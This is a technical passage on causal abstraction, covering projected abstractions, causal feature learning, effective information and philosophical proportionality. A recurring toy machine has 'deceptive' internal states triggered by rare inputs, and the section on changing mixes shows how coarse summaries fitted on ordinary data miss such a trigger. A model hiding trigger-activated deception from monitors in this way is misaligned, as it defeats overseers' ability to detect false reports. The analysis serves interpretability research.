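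The modeller no longer chooses $\omega$, because $\tau$ determines it. To find the counterpart of a low-level intervention, the modeller applies $\tau$ to all the low-level states compatible with it. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention, that high-level intervention is the counterpart. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no counterpart. Beckers and Halpern give the example of 99 voters in three groups of 33, where $\tau$ keeps the number of votes in favour in each group. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes its total, so this intervention has a counterpart. Making one voter vote in favour has no counterpart, because it rules out a total of zero without fixing the total, whereas a high-level intervention either fixes a group's total or leaves it unrestricted.

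*Strong* $\tau$-abstraction drops the modeller's list of allowed interventions. The equation must hold for every low-level intervention that has a counterpart, and every conceivable high-level intervention must be the counterpart of something. Useful summaries can fail either requirement:

- Describe a moving object by its kinetic energy $\tfrac12 mv^2$ and its potential energy $9.81\,mh$. Setting the mass alone still leaves every pair of energies possible, since speed and height could be anything, so its counterpart is "do nothing". But changing the mass of an actual object at a given speed and height does change its energies. The summary works only if interventions set mass, speed and height together.
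- Describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels by the number of black pixels in its upper half and in its left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are too, so nobody can set one count and leave the other unrestricted.

A *constructive* abstraction is a strong one in which each high-level variable summarises its own group of low-level variables. The groups don't overlap, and the summary ignores any variables left over. Beckers and Halpern expected this to be the most useful notion in practice. It is hard to satisfy in neural networks because a single neuron often contributes to several features, much as a pixel in the top left quarter contributes to both counts. A change of coordinates (an alignment map) may separate features that overlap in individual neurons, and interchange interventions can then test whether the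 separation is correct.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) takes probabilities and causal effects as basic instead of deriving them from equations. A single map then determines how both states and interventions translate, so there is no separate $\omega$ to choose.

### When the match is only approximate

Few summaries of real systems commute exactly with interventions. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives a climate example in which the detailed model has wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points of the equatorial Pacific. An earlier project had used causal feature learning, which builds macro-variables from data, to reduce these to one variable for wind and one for temperature. One value of the temperature variable matched El Niño. The smaller model was informative about the effects of wind, but its predictions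 only approximated the actual outcomes. The ideal gas law is also inexact for real gases but still very useful.

To measure the error in the worst case, one chooses a distance $d$ between high-level states and finds the largest gap between the two routes:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{u,\,i}\; d\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\; M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega_\tau(i)\big)\Big)$$

An error of zero means the equation for $\tau$-abstraction holds exactly. Allowing more interventions can never reduce $\varepsilon$ for a given summary, and often increases it. The choice of $d$ determines how bad it is to confuse one high-level state with another. Averaging over outside conditions instead of taking the maximum would again hide large but rare errors.

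Some interventions on a summary may not be meaningful. Beckers and colleagues ask what it would mean, under the ideal gas law, to change the temperature of a gas while keeping its pressure and volume constant. A list of allowed interventions can leave out such cases so they don't count as errors.

Fitting cannot remove the error that an ambiguous intervention causes. If two ways of setting the same cell lead to an outcome with probabilities $p$ and $q$, any single forecast is wrong by at least $|p - q|/2$ for one of them.

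### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state the requirement that total cholesterol violates as the abstract invariance condition. Micro-states in the same cell must have the same summarised effects. Formally, if $\tau(v) = \tau(v')$, then

$$\tau_C\big(f_C(v, u)\big) = \tau_C\big(f_C(v', u)\big)$$

for every outside condition $u$ and every group $C$ of low-level variables that forms one high-level variable. Here $f_C$ computes the variables in the group from their direct causes, and $\tau_C$ summarises them. This is the commuting condition from before, applied to each high-level variable separately and with outside influences held equal. The effects of $v$ and $v'$ may differ in detail, as long as the summary ignores those details too.

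The paper quantifies the cholesterol case with a simplified model in which LDL and HDL are each 0 or 1. The probability of heart disease is 0.9 when LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, and 0.1 when LDL is 0 and HDL is 1. Total cholesterol is 1 in both cases, so a model that uses only the total must assign them the same probability. The best compromise, 0.5, is off by 0.4 in each case.

Whether a cell meets the condition depends on which effects the model includes. The cell "says 1" meets it if the report is the only effect, but fails if the model also includes the lamp. Xia and Bareinboim point out that researchers usually assume the condition holds and can't check it, because they don't know the true equations. We know a neural network's equations, but it has far too many pairs of micro-states to compare. Any method that compresses activations into fewer dimensions violates the condition if it loses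 information that matters downstream.

### Projected abstractions

One response to a violation is to refine the summary until the condition holds. Xia and Bareinboim instead keep the coarse cells and treat the lost information as chance. They call the result a projected abstraction and build it from the detailed model as follows:

1. Split each variable into the part that the summary keeps, which is the cell, and a hidden part that identifies the micro-state inside the cell.
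2. Treat the hidden part as exogenous noise. Given the cell and the variable's direct causes, each micro-state gets the probability with which it normally occurs under those circumstances. (If hidden common causes are present, the probabilities depend on them too.)
3. To compute a high-level variable, combine cell and hidden part to recover the micro-states of its causes, run the original equations, and summarise the result.

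Setting a cell now means drawing one of its micro-states at random and setting that. Their example is a data scientist who studies whether insurance plans lead to approved claims. Plans A and C get 90 per cent of claims approved and plan B gets 10 per cent. A and B are cheap, so the summary merges them. Half of the plans that each of two companies offers are cheap. At the first company, 80 per cent of the cheap plans are plan A, and at the second only 20 per cent are. The effect of choosing a cheap plan is then

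$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

at the first company and 0.26 at the second. If 70 per cent of customers are with the first company, the overall figure is about 0.60. If the customers are evenly divided, it is 0.50, although no plan has changed.

Xia and Bareinboim prove that a projected abstraction agrees with the detailed model on every query expressible in terms of the cells, including observed frequencies, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals. This holds because they define a high-level intervention as a random draw from the cell. The abstraction therefore can't predict the result for a customer who chooses plan B, or for a patient whose diet raises LDL.

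The probabilities for the draw are also a convention. One option in the paper is to use whichever micro-state the system would have been in anyway, but this gives no answer when the system would have been in a different cell. It also requires information that an experimenter usually can't observe after intervening. Equal weights would ignore that some micro-states are much more common than others. Using the normal frequencies is reasonable if future interventions will resemble past behaviour, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

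Merging also changes the apparent causal structure. In the detailed insurance model, the company affects approval only through the plan. In the summary, the company still affects the chance of approval after one has fixed "cheap", because it indicates which cheap plan is likely, so the summary needs an extra arrow from company to approval. Similarly, if two lamps read $x$ from the four-state machine, setting "says 1" leaves each lamp uncertain, yet they are always both on or both off, so the summary needs a hidden common cause. Xia and Bareinboim give rules for adding such arrows and test the effect of these arrows on coloured images of digits, reduced to "light" or "dark". A model without the extra arrows failed to learn the correct causal effect even with more data, while the error of a model that had them kept falling.

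Another experiment generated images of digits from a summary as small as one bit. The images looked good and showed the right effects of interventions, whereas an earlier method failed with one bit. The new method samples plausible details to replace the missing ones and doesn't recover those of the original image, so a realistic reconstruction is not evidence that the summary kept the original details.

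### When the mix inside a cell changes

The insurance figures depended on which company the customers used. For the four-state machine, they depend on how often the trigger appears. Let $g = 1$, let the trigger be independent of the door, and fit a projected abstraction that doesn't include the trigger as a variable. The probability that the lamp lights after someone sets "says 1" is then the share of honest states in that cell:

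| Share of inputs with the trigger | Lamp lights, if half of all doors are locked | Lamp lights, if 1 door in 100 is locked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| all | 0 | 0 |

Changing the inputs alone moves the macro-effect from 1 to 0. The right-hand column also shows that a rare trigger can matter a lot when true reports of the same kind are rare. If only one door in 100 is locked, a trigger on one input in 100 produces as many false reports of a locked door as true ones.

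A summary fitted on ordinary inputs therefore depends on both the effect of each micro-state in a cell and how often those inputs produce it. If the trigger is absent from those inputs, the summary predicts that the lamp will always light, which is wrong once the trigger appears. The prediction can also fail on ordinary inputs if someone sets the cell by hand, because they have to write in a particular micro-state and may choose one that ordinary inputs would not have produced.

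Including the trigger as a variable solves the problem in this case. When the trigger is absent, every state in "says 1" is honest and the lamp lights, and when it is present, every state is deceptive and the lamp stays off. But learning this requires either data that contain triggered inputs or the machine's equations. If neither is available, the mix is unknown, and the macro-effect could be anything between the lowest and highest effects of the micro-states in the cell. The probability of heart disease when total cholesterol is 1 could then be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the probability that the lamp lights could be anywhere from 0 to 1, which excludes nothing.

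## Building macro-variables from effects and from what is at stake

Causal feature learning builds macro-variables by starting from effects. It puts two states in the same cell only if intervening to set either one would have the same consequences. Total cholesterol fails as a macro-variable because people chose it first and only later asked what effects its values have.

### Merging states that have the same effect

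Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, developed the method for images that influence a behaviour, such as whether a neuron fires. If $I$ is the image and $T$ the behaviour, two images $i$ and $j$ share a cell of the causal partition when

$$P(T \mid \text{do}(I = i)) = P(T \mid \text{do}(I = j))$$

The observational partition uses the same rule without the "do", so it groups images together if the behaviour is equally likely to follow each of them in ordinary data. The two partitions can differ if something hidden influences both the image and the behaviour.

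In the main example, two hidden coins determine the image. If the first lands heads, the image contains a vertical bar, and the neuron becomes more likely to fire for reasons unrelated to the image. If the second lands heads, the image contains a horizontal bar, which itself makes the neuron more likely to fire.

| Image contains | Chance of firing, if one merely sees the image | Chance of firing, if someone sets the image |
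|---|---|---|
| no bar | 0 | 0.17 |
| vertical bar only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| horizontal bar only | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| both bars | 1 | 0.83 |

An observer who sees a vertical bar learns that the first coin landed heads, but an experimenter who draws the bar learns nothing about the coin. When the experimenter draws an image with a horizontal bar, the chance of firing is therefore the average of 0.67 and 1, with or without a vertical bar. As a result, the observational partition has four cells and the causal partition has two. Chalupka and colleagues call the vertical bar a spurious correlate, and they prove that the causal cell and the spurious correlate together contain everything in the image that helps to predict the behaviour. Predicting whether the neuron fires requires all four cells, while controlling it through the image requires only the two causal ones.

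### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In this example, one can get the causal partition by merging whole observational cells. The Causal Coarsening Theorem states that this is almost always possible. The original version contained an error, and Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, gives a corrected one. It makes these assumptions:

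- All variables are discrete.
- The behaviour comes after the image and does not influence it.
- A hidden variable $H$ accounts for every common cause of the two.
- Two partitions of the images are fixed in advance. One is the causal partition. The other, the confounding partition, groups images that are equally likely under every value of $H$.

The causal partition is a coarsening of the observational partition for all joint distributions of $T$, $H$ and $I$ that produce these two partitions, except for a set of measure zero.

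This can save a great many experiments:

1. Use ordinary data to sort the images into observational cells.
2. Pick one image from each cell, set it repeatedly, and measure how often the behaviour follows.
3. Merge the cells that gave the same result.

In the example with the bars, the theorem lets an experimenter test only four images instead of all roughly $10^{30}$ black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels.

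Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, extend the theorem to continuous outcomes by dividing them into bins. They also point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful summary, because if every micro-state has a different effect, each one gets its own cell.

### What "measure zero" leaves open

A set of measure zero has no volume, like a line drawn across a square. A dart thrown at random has probability zero of landing exactly on the line, but the line still exists. Exceptions to the theorem exist too, and one is easy to construct. Let the hidden variable be a fair coin. Image A makes the neuron fire with probability 0.6 however the coin lands. Image B makes it fire with probability 0.7 after heads and 0.2 after tails, and 80 per cent of B's appearances follow heads. In ordinary data, the chance of firing after B is

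$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

This is the same as for A, so A and B share an observational cell. But if an experimenter sets B, the coin is heads only half the time, and the chance is 0.45. Anyone who tests only one image from this cell and applies the result to the other will get the second one wrong.

If 81 per cent of B's appearances follow heads instead, B's observed probability becomes 0.605 and the exception technically disappears. But detecting the difference reliably would take about 150,000 observations of each image. Such near misses do have nonzero volume, and the theorem does not protect against them when data are finite.

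Measure zero also means "improbable" only if the parameters found in nature are distributed roughly as if drawn at random from a continuous range. Kinney and Watson make this caveat about results of this kind in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020). Chalupka acknowledges a related difficulty, which is that among all possible distributions, it is just as exceptional for two images to have exactly the same underlying parameters as it is for different parameters to balance by accident. The theorem treats only the accidental balance as a coincidence because it assumes that macro-variables exist and make some parameters equal.

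A neural network's weights are not drawn at random either. If training rewards two internal states for producing the same visible result on the training data, it may create the balance that the theorem treats as a coincidence. But researchers can intervene on a network directly, so they can at least test several members of each cell.

### Wind and temperature over the Pacific

The effect may also have too many values to handle individually. Causal feature learning then groups these values into cells as well, merging two values if they are equally likely under every setting of the cause. The wind and temperature variables in the El Niño example came from this method. It was applied to 13,140 pairs of wind and temperature maps, each map with 9 by 55 points. The algorithm was given no description of El Niño or La Niña, and it sorted the wind maps and the temperature maps into four patterns each.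 El Niño tended to accompany westerly winds, and another temperature pattern, which Chalupka identifies as La Niña, tended to accompany easterly winds.

Nobody intervened on the Pacific, so this result is a causal hypothesis that agrees with what climate scientists already believed. Chalupka also argues that the correct set of cells for the wind depends on the effect of interest. He expects that the wind patterns would generally have to be different if the effect were average income in the United States.

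### Two brands of cigarettes

Kinney and Watson accept that macro-variables depend on the task, but think the choice of effect variable isn't enough to specify it. In their example, a person can smoke Marlboro, smoke another brand or not smoke. The effect is the age at death, with these (invented) probabilities:

| Habit | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 |
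| Other brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 |
| No smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 |

Causal feature learning keeps the two brands apart because their probabilities differ by a few thousandths. It merges death before 50 with death after 90 because the columns for these two outcomes are identical. This merging makes sense for inferring a person's smoking habits from their age at death, since either outcome gives the same information. But almost anyone deciding whether to smoke would want to distinguish the two outcomes.

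Kinney and Watson therefore add a utility for each combination of habit and age at death, which expresses how much a particular person values it:

| Habit | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | −950 | 1,100 | 2,100 | 2,150 |
| Other brand | −990 | 1,050 | 2,050 | 2,145 |
| No smoking | −1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,050 |

Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding across the row gives the expected utility of each habit. For Marlboro it is

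$$0.026 \times (-950) + 0.25 \times 1100 + 0.698 \times 2100 + 0.026 \times 2150 = 1772.0$$

For the other brand it is 1,729.3, and for not smoking 1,947.05. This person should not smoke.

In pragmatic causal feature learning, two effects merge if they have the same utility whatever the person does. The four age groups here all have different utilities, so none merge. Two causes merge if both have the highest expected utility or if neither does. The causes therefore form two cells, {no smoking} and {Marlboro, other brand}, which is how most people would describe the choice.

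### Best and not best

This rule never produces more than two cells for the cause, whatever the utilities are. If we add a drug that always kills before 50, with a utility of −1,000, and a habit of one cigarette a year, with an expected utility of 1,946, neither is the best option, so both join the two brands in one cell. The members of that cell now range from almost harmless to certainly fatal.

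The merging does no harm to a person who can always choose the best option and does so, but it is harmful if that option becomes unavailable. If the person has to smoke one of the two brands, Marlboro has the higher expected utility, so the brands belong in different cells. Whether two options are equivalent thus depends on which other options are available.

A change of taste also moves the boundary, as a change of reward did for the robot with the parcels. If someone enjoys Marlboro enough to raise all its utilities by 200, Marlboro's expected utility rises to 1,972, and the cells become {Marlboro} and {other brand, no smoking}. Smokers of the other brand now share a cell with non-smokers, although no probability of death has changed.

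Kinney and Watson also applied their method to the Pacific data, for an imaginary agent who strongly prefers temperatures near 26°C. The four wind patterns effectively reduced to two: an extreme version of the westerly pattern, and everything else. Kinney and Watson anticipate the objection that this result describes the agent and not the ocean, and reply that all discovery, including the discovery of which large-scale states matter, serves some goal. That is a good defence of letting goals influence the summary, but it doesn't justify discarding everything except which act is best.

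### Keeping rare, severe outcomes visible

Suppose that the four-state machine has $g = 1$ and that the trigger appears on one input in 10,000, so that one report in 10,000 is false. Its user can either rely on the reports or check every door. Relying on a report gains 1 if it is true and loses $L$ if it is false, while checking always yields 0. The expected value of relying on this machine is

$$0.9999 - 0.0001\,L$$

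which is positive as long as $L$ is below 9,999. Up to that point, relying is the best policy whether $g$ is 0 or 1, so a summary that only has to identify the best policy can discard $g$. Above it, the user should check the doors if $g = 1$ but not if $g = 0$, so the summary has to keep $g$. The size of the loss alone determines whether the distinction may go. And if $L$ is 9,000, a summary that discards $g$ recommends the right policy but contains no sign that the policy sometimes leads to a loss of 9,000.

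The algorithm that Kinney and Watson run draws finer distinctions than their definition, since it groups causes with similar expected utilities. In a simulation with four causes, it merged the two with an expected utility of 2.25 and kept the other two, at 4.50 and 7.50, separate. It would also separate the fatal drug from the cigarettes. But because expected utility is an average, the algorithm would merge a cause that guarantees a utility of 990 with one that gives a 99 per cent chance of 1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of 0.

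A better approach for this purpose is to use the stakes only to sort outcomes into cells, separating those that are different enough to keep apart and giving severe ones cells of their own. Two causes then merge only if they give each cell the same probability. Eberhardt's lecture slides, *Causal Macro Variables*, describe the same two steps, deliberately coarsening the effect and then merging causes, but without reference to stakes. The resulting summary depends on someone's judgement of what is severe, but no longer on which act is best.

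Exact equality would still separate the two brands, so this approach needs a tolerance. The probability of death before 50 is 0.026 for Marlboro smokers, 0.024 for smokers of the other brand and 0.001 for non-smokers. A tolerance of 0.03 on the difference between probabilities would merge all three groups, although smoking makes early death at least 24 times as likely. For rare outcomes, the tolerance should therefore apply to the ratio of the probabilities. The two brands' risks differ by a factor of only 1.08, so a ratio tolerance can sensibly merge them while keeping non-smokers separate.

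Tolerances that apply to averages are riskier. Huang and colleagues prove that approximate causal partitions always exist, in the sense that any sizeable share of a cell has nearly the same average effect as the whole cell. A number $\varepsilon$ sets both how large the share must be and how close the averages must be. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, roughly one state in a hundred could have any effect at all without breaking the condition.

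### Choosing the grain by effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues propose to choose the level of detail without any reference to goals. Their measure, effective information, depends only on the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defines it by imagining an experimenter who sets a system to each of its $n$ states equally often and observes the next state. If $P_i$ is the distribution of next states after setting state $i$, and $\bar P$ is the average of these distributions, then

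$$\text{EI} = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(P_i)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. Effective information is high if each state leads reliably to a successor that few other states share.

In one of Hoel's examples, a system moves at random among seven of its eight states, and the eighth state always leads back to itself. The average distribution over next states is uniform, which gives 3 bits, and each of the seven noisy states leaves $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits of uncertainty. The effective information is therefore $3 - \tfrac78 \times 2.81 \approx 0.54$ bits. Merging the seven states into one leaves two states that each lead back to themselves, which raises the effective information to 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence and compares it to an error-correcting code, which sends fewer distinct messages but reliably.

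Here the merged states all have the same effect at the level of the cells. Maximising effective information does not require this, as a three-state device shows. It is running in states a and b, and has permanently failed in state c:

| From | to a | to b | to c (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The full description has an effective information of 0.73 bits. Merging a and b into "running" raises it to 0.76, the highest of any partition. But a summary meant to warn of failure should keep a and b separate, because the device has a 20 per cent chance of failing at the next step from b and no chance from a.

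Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the theory allows ambiguous interventions of this kind. Hoel defines setting a macro-state as setting each of its micro-states equally often, which would make the chance of failure from "running" 10 per cent. This is a convention, like the random draw in a projected abstraction, and an experimenter who always sets b will see twice as many failures. Eberhardt and Lee also show that the order of operations can matter. The chance of failure over two steps is 19 per cent if one merges a and b before running the summary, but 20 per cent if one works out the two-step probabilities for a and b and then averages them.

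They trace these problems to the averaging and to the uniform distribution of interventions, which comes from the theorist, not the system. In the device, the uniform distribution accounts for the whole gain. The imagined experimenter sets c one time in three in the full description but one time in two after the merging. If c keeps its weight of one third and the merged state gets the other two thirds, the merged description has 0.66 bits, less than the original 0.73. Merging can never increase this quantity if the weights stay the same. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this as an objection, and Hoel and a colleague acknowledge it in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022). They add that some individual transitions still show a gain under observed frequencies, though the average does not.

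Hoel defends equal weights by analogy with randomised trials, where how common a treatment is in ordinary life should not affect the estimate of its effect. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) adds that interventions on a light switch should not have to be weighted by the number of atoms in it. A referee of Eberhardt and Lee's paper considered equal weights acceptable for studying a mechanism in itself but not for studying what a system actually does.

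The 2025 version of the theory also discards merged descriptions whose dynamics are inconsistent with the detailed ones, which would probably rule out merging a and b. Hoel still recommends equal weights but reports gains without them. The new score divides the information by its maximum, $\log_2 n$ for n states, so it can rise when the information falls. For the device with fixed weights, it rises from 46 per cent (0.73 of a possible 1.58 bits) to 66 per cent (0.66 of a possible 1 bit). In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) compare every partition with the finer ones below it and keep all those that add to the score, rather than looking for a single best level as before. In a system with five states, 5 of the 52 possible partitions remain.

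A neural network with fixed weights usually has no randomness between layers, so merging states can raise its effective information only where different states lead to the same successor. This happens in the four-state machine. If the report is the only effect, the four intermediate states have an effective information of 1 bit, and so do the two output cells. Effective information therefore stays the same when each honest state is merged with the deceptive state that produces the same report.

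## What philosophers ask of a coarse description

Philosophers who study explanation ask how much detail a good explanation should contain, and many of them start from the same example. Sophie is a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. "Because it was red" explains this better than "because it was scarlet", which wrongly suggests that the exact shade mattered. "Because it was coloured" would be too broad, since Sophie ignores blue targets.

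### Causes that are just enough

The example belongs to a theory on which causes should be proportional to their effects. As Yablo explains in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, nothing less than a proportional cause would have produced the effect, and nothing more was needed. The exact version uses screening off, where one candidate cause $x$ screens off another, $y$, if the effect would still have occurred had $x$ occurred without $y$. No part of a proportional cause may screen it off, and the cause must screen off everything it is part of. "Part" has a logical sense here. Being red is part of being scarlet, because whatever is scarlet is red and something more.

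Scarlet fails this test because Sophie would still have pecked if the target had been a different shade of red. Red therefore screens off scarlet. Red passes because she would have ignored a target that was coloured but not red. If her trainer had rewarded only pecks at crimson, red would be too coarse, and crimson would be the proportional cause of a peck at a crimson target. So the right grain depends on how the pigeon responds to colours as well as on the colours themselves.

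Yablo's own concern is whether mental states cause anything. A brain state seems to be enough to make someone wince, which appears to leave no causal role for the person's pain. But if the person would still have winced had different neural activity produced the same pain, then the pain screens off the brain state and is the better candidate for the cause of the wince.

The test compares a candidate cause only with coarser and finer versions of itself. Yablo argues that comparing it with every other possible cause would be far too strict, since any intermediate step between cause and effect could then disqualify the cause. He calculates that if each candidate has an even chance of screening off each of the others, two candidates eliminate each other 56 per cent of the time, and five candidates are all eliminated 98 per cent of the time.

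Even the moderate version is implausible as a requirement for a causal claim to be true. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober considered a quantity $Y$ that equals 6 both when $X = 3$ and when $X = 22$. If $X$ was 3 on some occasion, it would be absurd to deny that $X = 3$ caused $Y = 6$ just because $X = 3$ gives more detail than $Y = 6$ requires. McDonnell (2016) calls the requirement a bug in the theories of causation that include it. The more defensible view is that the "scarlet" claim is true but explains less well.

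### Falsity and omission

Woodward's *Explanatory autonomy* (2018) develops this view within interventionism, a theory on which $X$ causes $Y$ if at least one intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. "Red" and "scarlet" both meet this minimal condition, since changing the target to blue stops the pecking. Explanations that meet it can still differ in quality because some leave things out, as "scarlet" omits that Sophie also pecks at crimson. Woodward distinguishes omission from falsity, which is claiming a dependence that doesn't exist. His later summary, *Proportionality* (2021), gives the claim that Sophie pecks because the target has some colour or other as an example of falsity. Omission and proportionality both come in degrees.

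Woodward's earlier formulation, from 2010, was stricter. It required an explanation to give accurate information about when each state of the effect occurs, and nothing more. Different values of the cause therefore had to correspond to different values of the effect. Since Sophie either pecks or doesn't, the cause could have only two values, and a variable that distinguished every shade would have been inferior.

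### Franklin-Hall's objection

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) shows that the 2010 criterion doesn't favour "red" after all. A variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, meets it equally well. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the values of cause and effect match one to one, just as they do for "red" and "not red". One can build such a variable for any event from the exact state that preceded it and one exact state that would have led to something else.

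A natural repair, though it favours causes that are too broad, is to require that the values of the cause cover every way in which the effect could occur or fail to occur. Red then counts as a better explanation than the variable with scarlet and cyan. Suppose, however, that Sophie also pecks if someone offers her food, tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her cerebellum. "Red target, food, tickling or stimulation" covers more possibilities than "red target", so it now counts as the better explanation. By this standard, an ecologist explaining a shortage of rabbits should say that there were many foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or an outbreak of rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens, instead of citing last season's boom in foxes. Nobody explains things this way, because such a list gives almost no information about what happened.

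Franklin-Hall also considers adding a preference for stability, that is, for causal relationships that depend on as few background conditions as possible. A red target makes Sophie peck only if there is light and the nerves from her eyes are intact. The long disjunction depends on these conditions as well as those for food, tickling and stimulation, so it is less stable. However, one can write the conditions into the variable ("red target with light and intact nerves, or tickling with ..."). The new variable has the value 1 exactly when Sophie pecks, so it covers every case, matches the effect one to one and depends on no background conditions. Franklin-Hall compares it to the explanation Molière mocked, that opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep.

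Jenner's smallest summary of a network has the same defect, since its abstraction map has already computed the output.

### Permitting coarse variables without requiring them

Woodward accepts the scarlet-and-cyan example and gives up the one-to-one requirement. His new criterion compares explanations of a fixed target, all of which already meet the minimal condition. Other things being equal, one should prefer those that more fully represent what the target depends on. The scarlet-and-cyan variable does badly on this criterion because it leaves out crimson, green and every other colour.

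The new criterion permits coarse variables but doesn't require them. An explanation can list every shade, as long as it also specifies which shades lead to pecking. It then represents the same dependence as "red" does, and neither is better. Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, makes this point with a picture that weighs 32 pounds and falls from a hook that holds 20. An explanation can say that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds, or it can give the exact weight and the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls. Hitchcock prefers the exact weight because it also helps to determine the cost of shipping and whether he can lift the picture. Woodward agrees that explaining several effects can call for more detail, but replies that an explanation need not include more than the chosen effect requires.

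He objects that the long disjunction lumps together separate variables. Two variables are distinct if every combination of their values is logically possible, and one can tickle Sophie whatever colour the target is. The causes also work through separate pathways, since a blindfold stops red targets from having an effect but doesn't stop tickling. The lumped variable can't represent these pathways, so it omits more than a model with a separate variable for each cause. The same objection applies to the version with built-in background conditions, since one can switch off the light without changing the target.

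Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, offers another reply. He restricts the demand for coverage to alternatives that exclude each other, as shades of a single target do. "Red" is then better than the variable with scarlet and cyan because it conveys everything that variable does and more. The disjunction doesn't convey everything "red" does, because it leaves out that turning the target green, and changing nothing else, would have prevented this particular peck. Blanchard concedes that proportionality alone doesn't rank "red" above the disjunction, so he adds a principle of specificity. By that principle the disjunction is worse because it suggests that preventing a tickle might have prevented the peck, although nobody was tickling Sophie.

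The replies work, but they establish less than many philosophers hoped for. Franklin-Hall asked whether interventionism can show that high-level explanations are sometimes *better*, and Woodward now argues only that they can be no worse for a given target. This weaker claim is still enough for deciding which distinctions a summary may discard. Blanchard's specificity also applies only to explanations of single events. He thinks a list of all the causes is a perfectly good explanation of why pigeons peck in general.

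### When further detail makes no difference

Woodward's permission to use a coarse variable rests on a relation he calls conditional irrelevance. Write $E(h)$ for the answer to the target question after someone sets the micro-state to $h$, and assume for simplicity that the system is deterministic. The micro-state is irrelevant to the target, conditional on the summary $\tau$, if

$$\tau(h) = \tau(h') \ \text{ implies } \ E(h) = E(h')$$

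for all micro-states $h$ and $h'$. Once the values of the macro-variables are fixed, no further change to the micro-state makes a difference. This resembles the abstract invariance condition, with a single target in place of all the effects in a model.

Unconditional irrelevance is much stronger. It requires $E(h) = E(h')$ for every pair of micro-states, including those in different cells. The shade of Sophie's target is irrelevant only given that the target is red, because changing it from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking. Woodward's full definition of conditional irrelevance also requires that the micro-state and the summary each make a difference unconditionally, so the term applies only when the details affect the outcome and the summary captures that effect.

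Conditional irrelevance requires all micro-states with the same macro-value to have the same effect. Multiple realisability, which means only that many micro-states share a macro-value, isn't enough. For example, many mixtures of LDL and HDL produce the same total cholesterol but have different effects on the heart. Conditional irrelevance concerns interventions rather than observed frequencies, because data in which a detail never varies can't show whether varying it would matter.

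Exact irrelevance is rare outside simple examples. Woodward allows weaker forms, in which a few exceptional micro-states matter or irrelevance holds only within a certain range. In a dilute gas, temperature, pressure and volume capture nearly everything about the molecules that matters to any one of these three quantities. The exceptional micro-states have measure zero.

### Details that matter and details that don't

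Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, states the relation in probabilities. Let $A$ be the fact to explain, $B$ a macro-state and $b$ a micro-state that belongs to it. In a kettle, $A$ is that the water boils, $B$ is its temperature and $b$ is the exact motion of its molecules. The micro-state is relevant to begin with, since $P(A \mid b) > P(A)$. It becomes irrelevant once the temperature is given if

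$$P(A \mid B, b) = P(A \mid B)$$

Robertson then calls $A$ autonomous from $b$ given $B$. Since autonomy relates three things, asking whether boiling is autonomous from molecular motion makes little sense without specifying a macro-state.

In her account, autonomy can be partial, because the equation may hold only approximately when some micro-states in $B$ are "deviant" and lead somewhere else. Her example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid, and its current position usually predicts its later position, whatever the rest of the grid looks like. The prediction fails if debris hits the glider. Adding a background condition that excludes such debris can make the prediction exact again, but finding the right condition may require studying the details that the summary leaves out.

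$P(A \mid B)$ averages over the micro-states in the cell, so rare deviant ones barely change it, even if $A$ never follows any of them. Robertson says how much precision to seek depends on one's purposes. "Smoking causes cancer" is detailed enough for health policy but may not be detailed enough for treating a particular patient.

### One summary, several targets

Conditional irrelevance can hold for one target and fail for another, even if the system and the summary stay the same. Suppose Hitchcock can lift at most 50 pounds. The two cells "up to 20 pounds" and "more than 20 pounds" are enough to determine whether a picture falls from the hook, but not whether he can lift it, because the second cell contains both a 32-pound picture and a 60-pound one.

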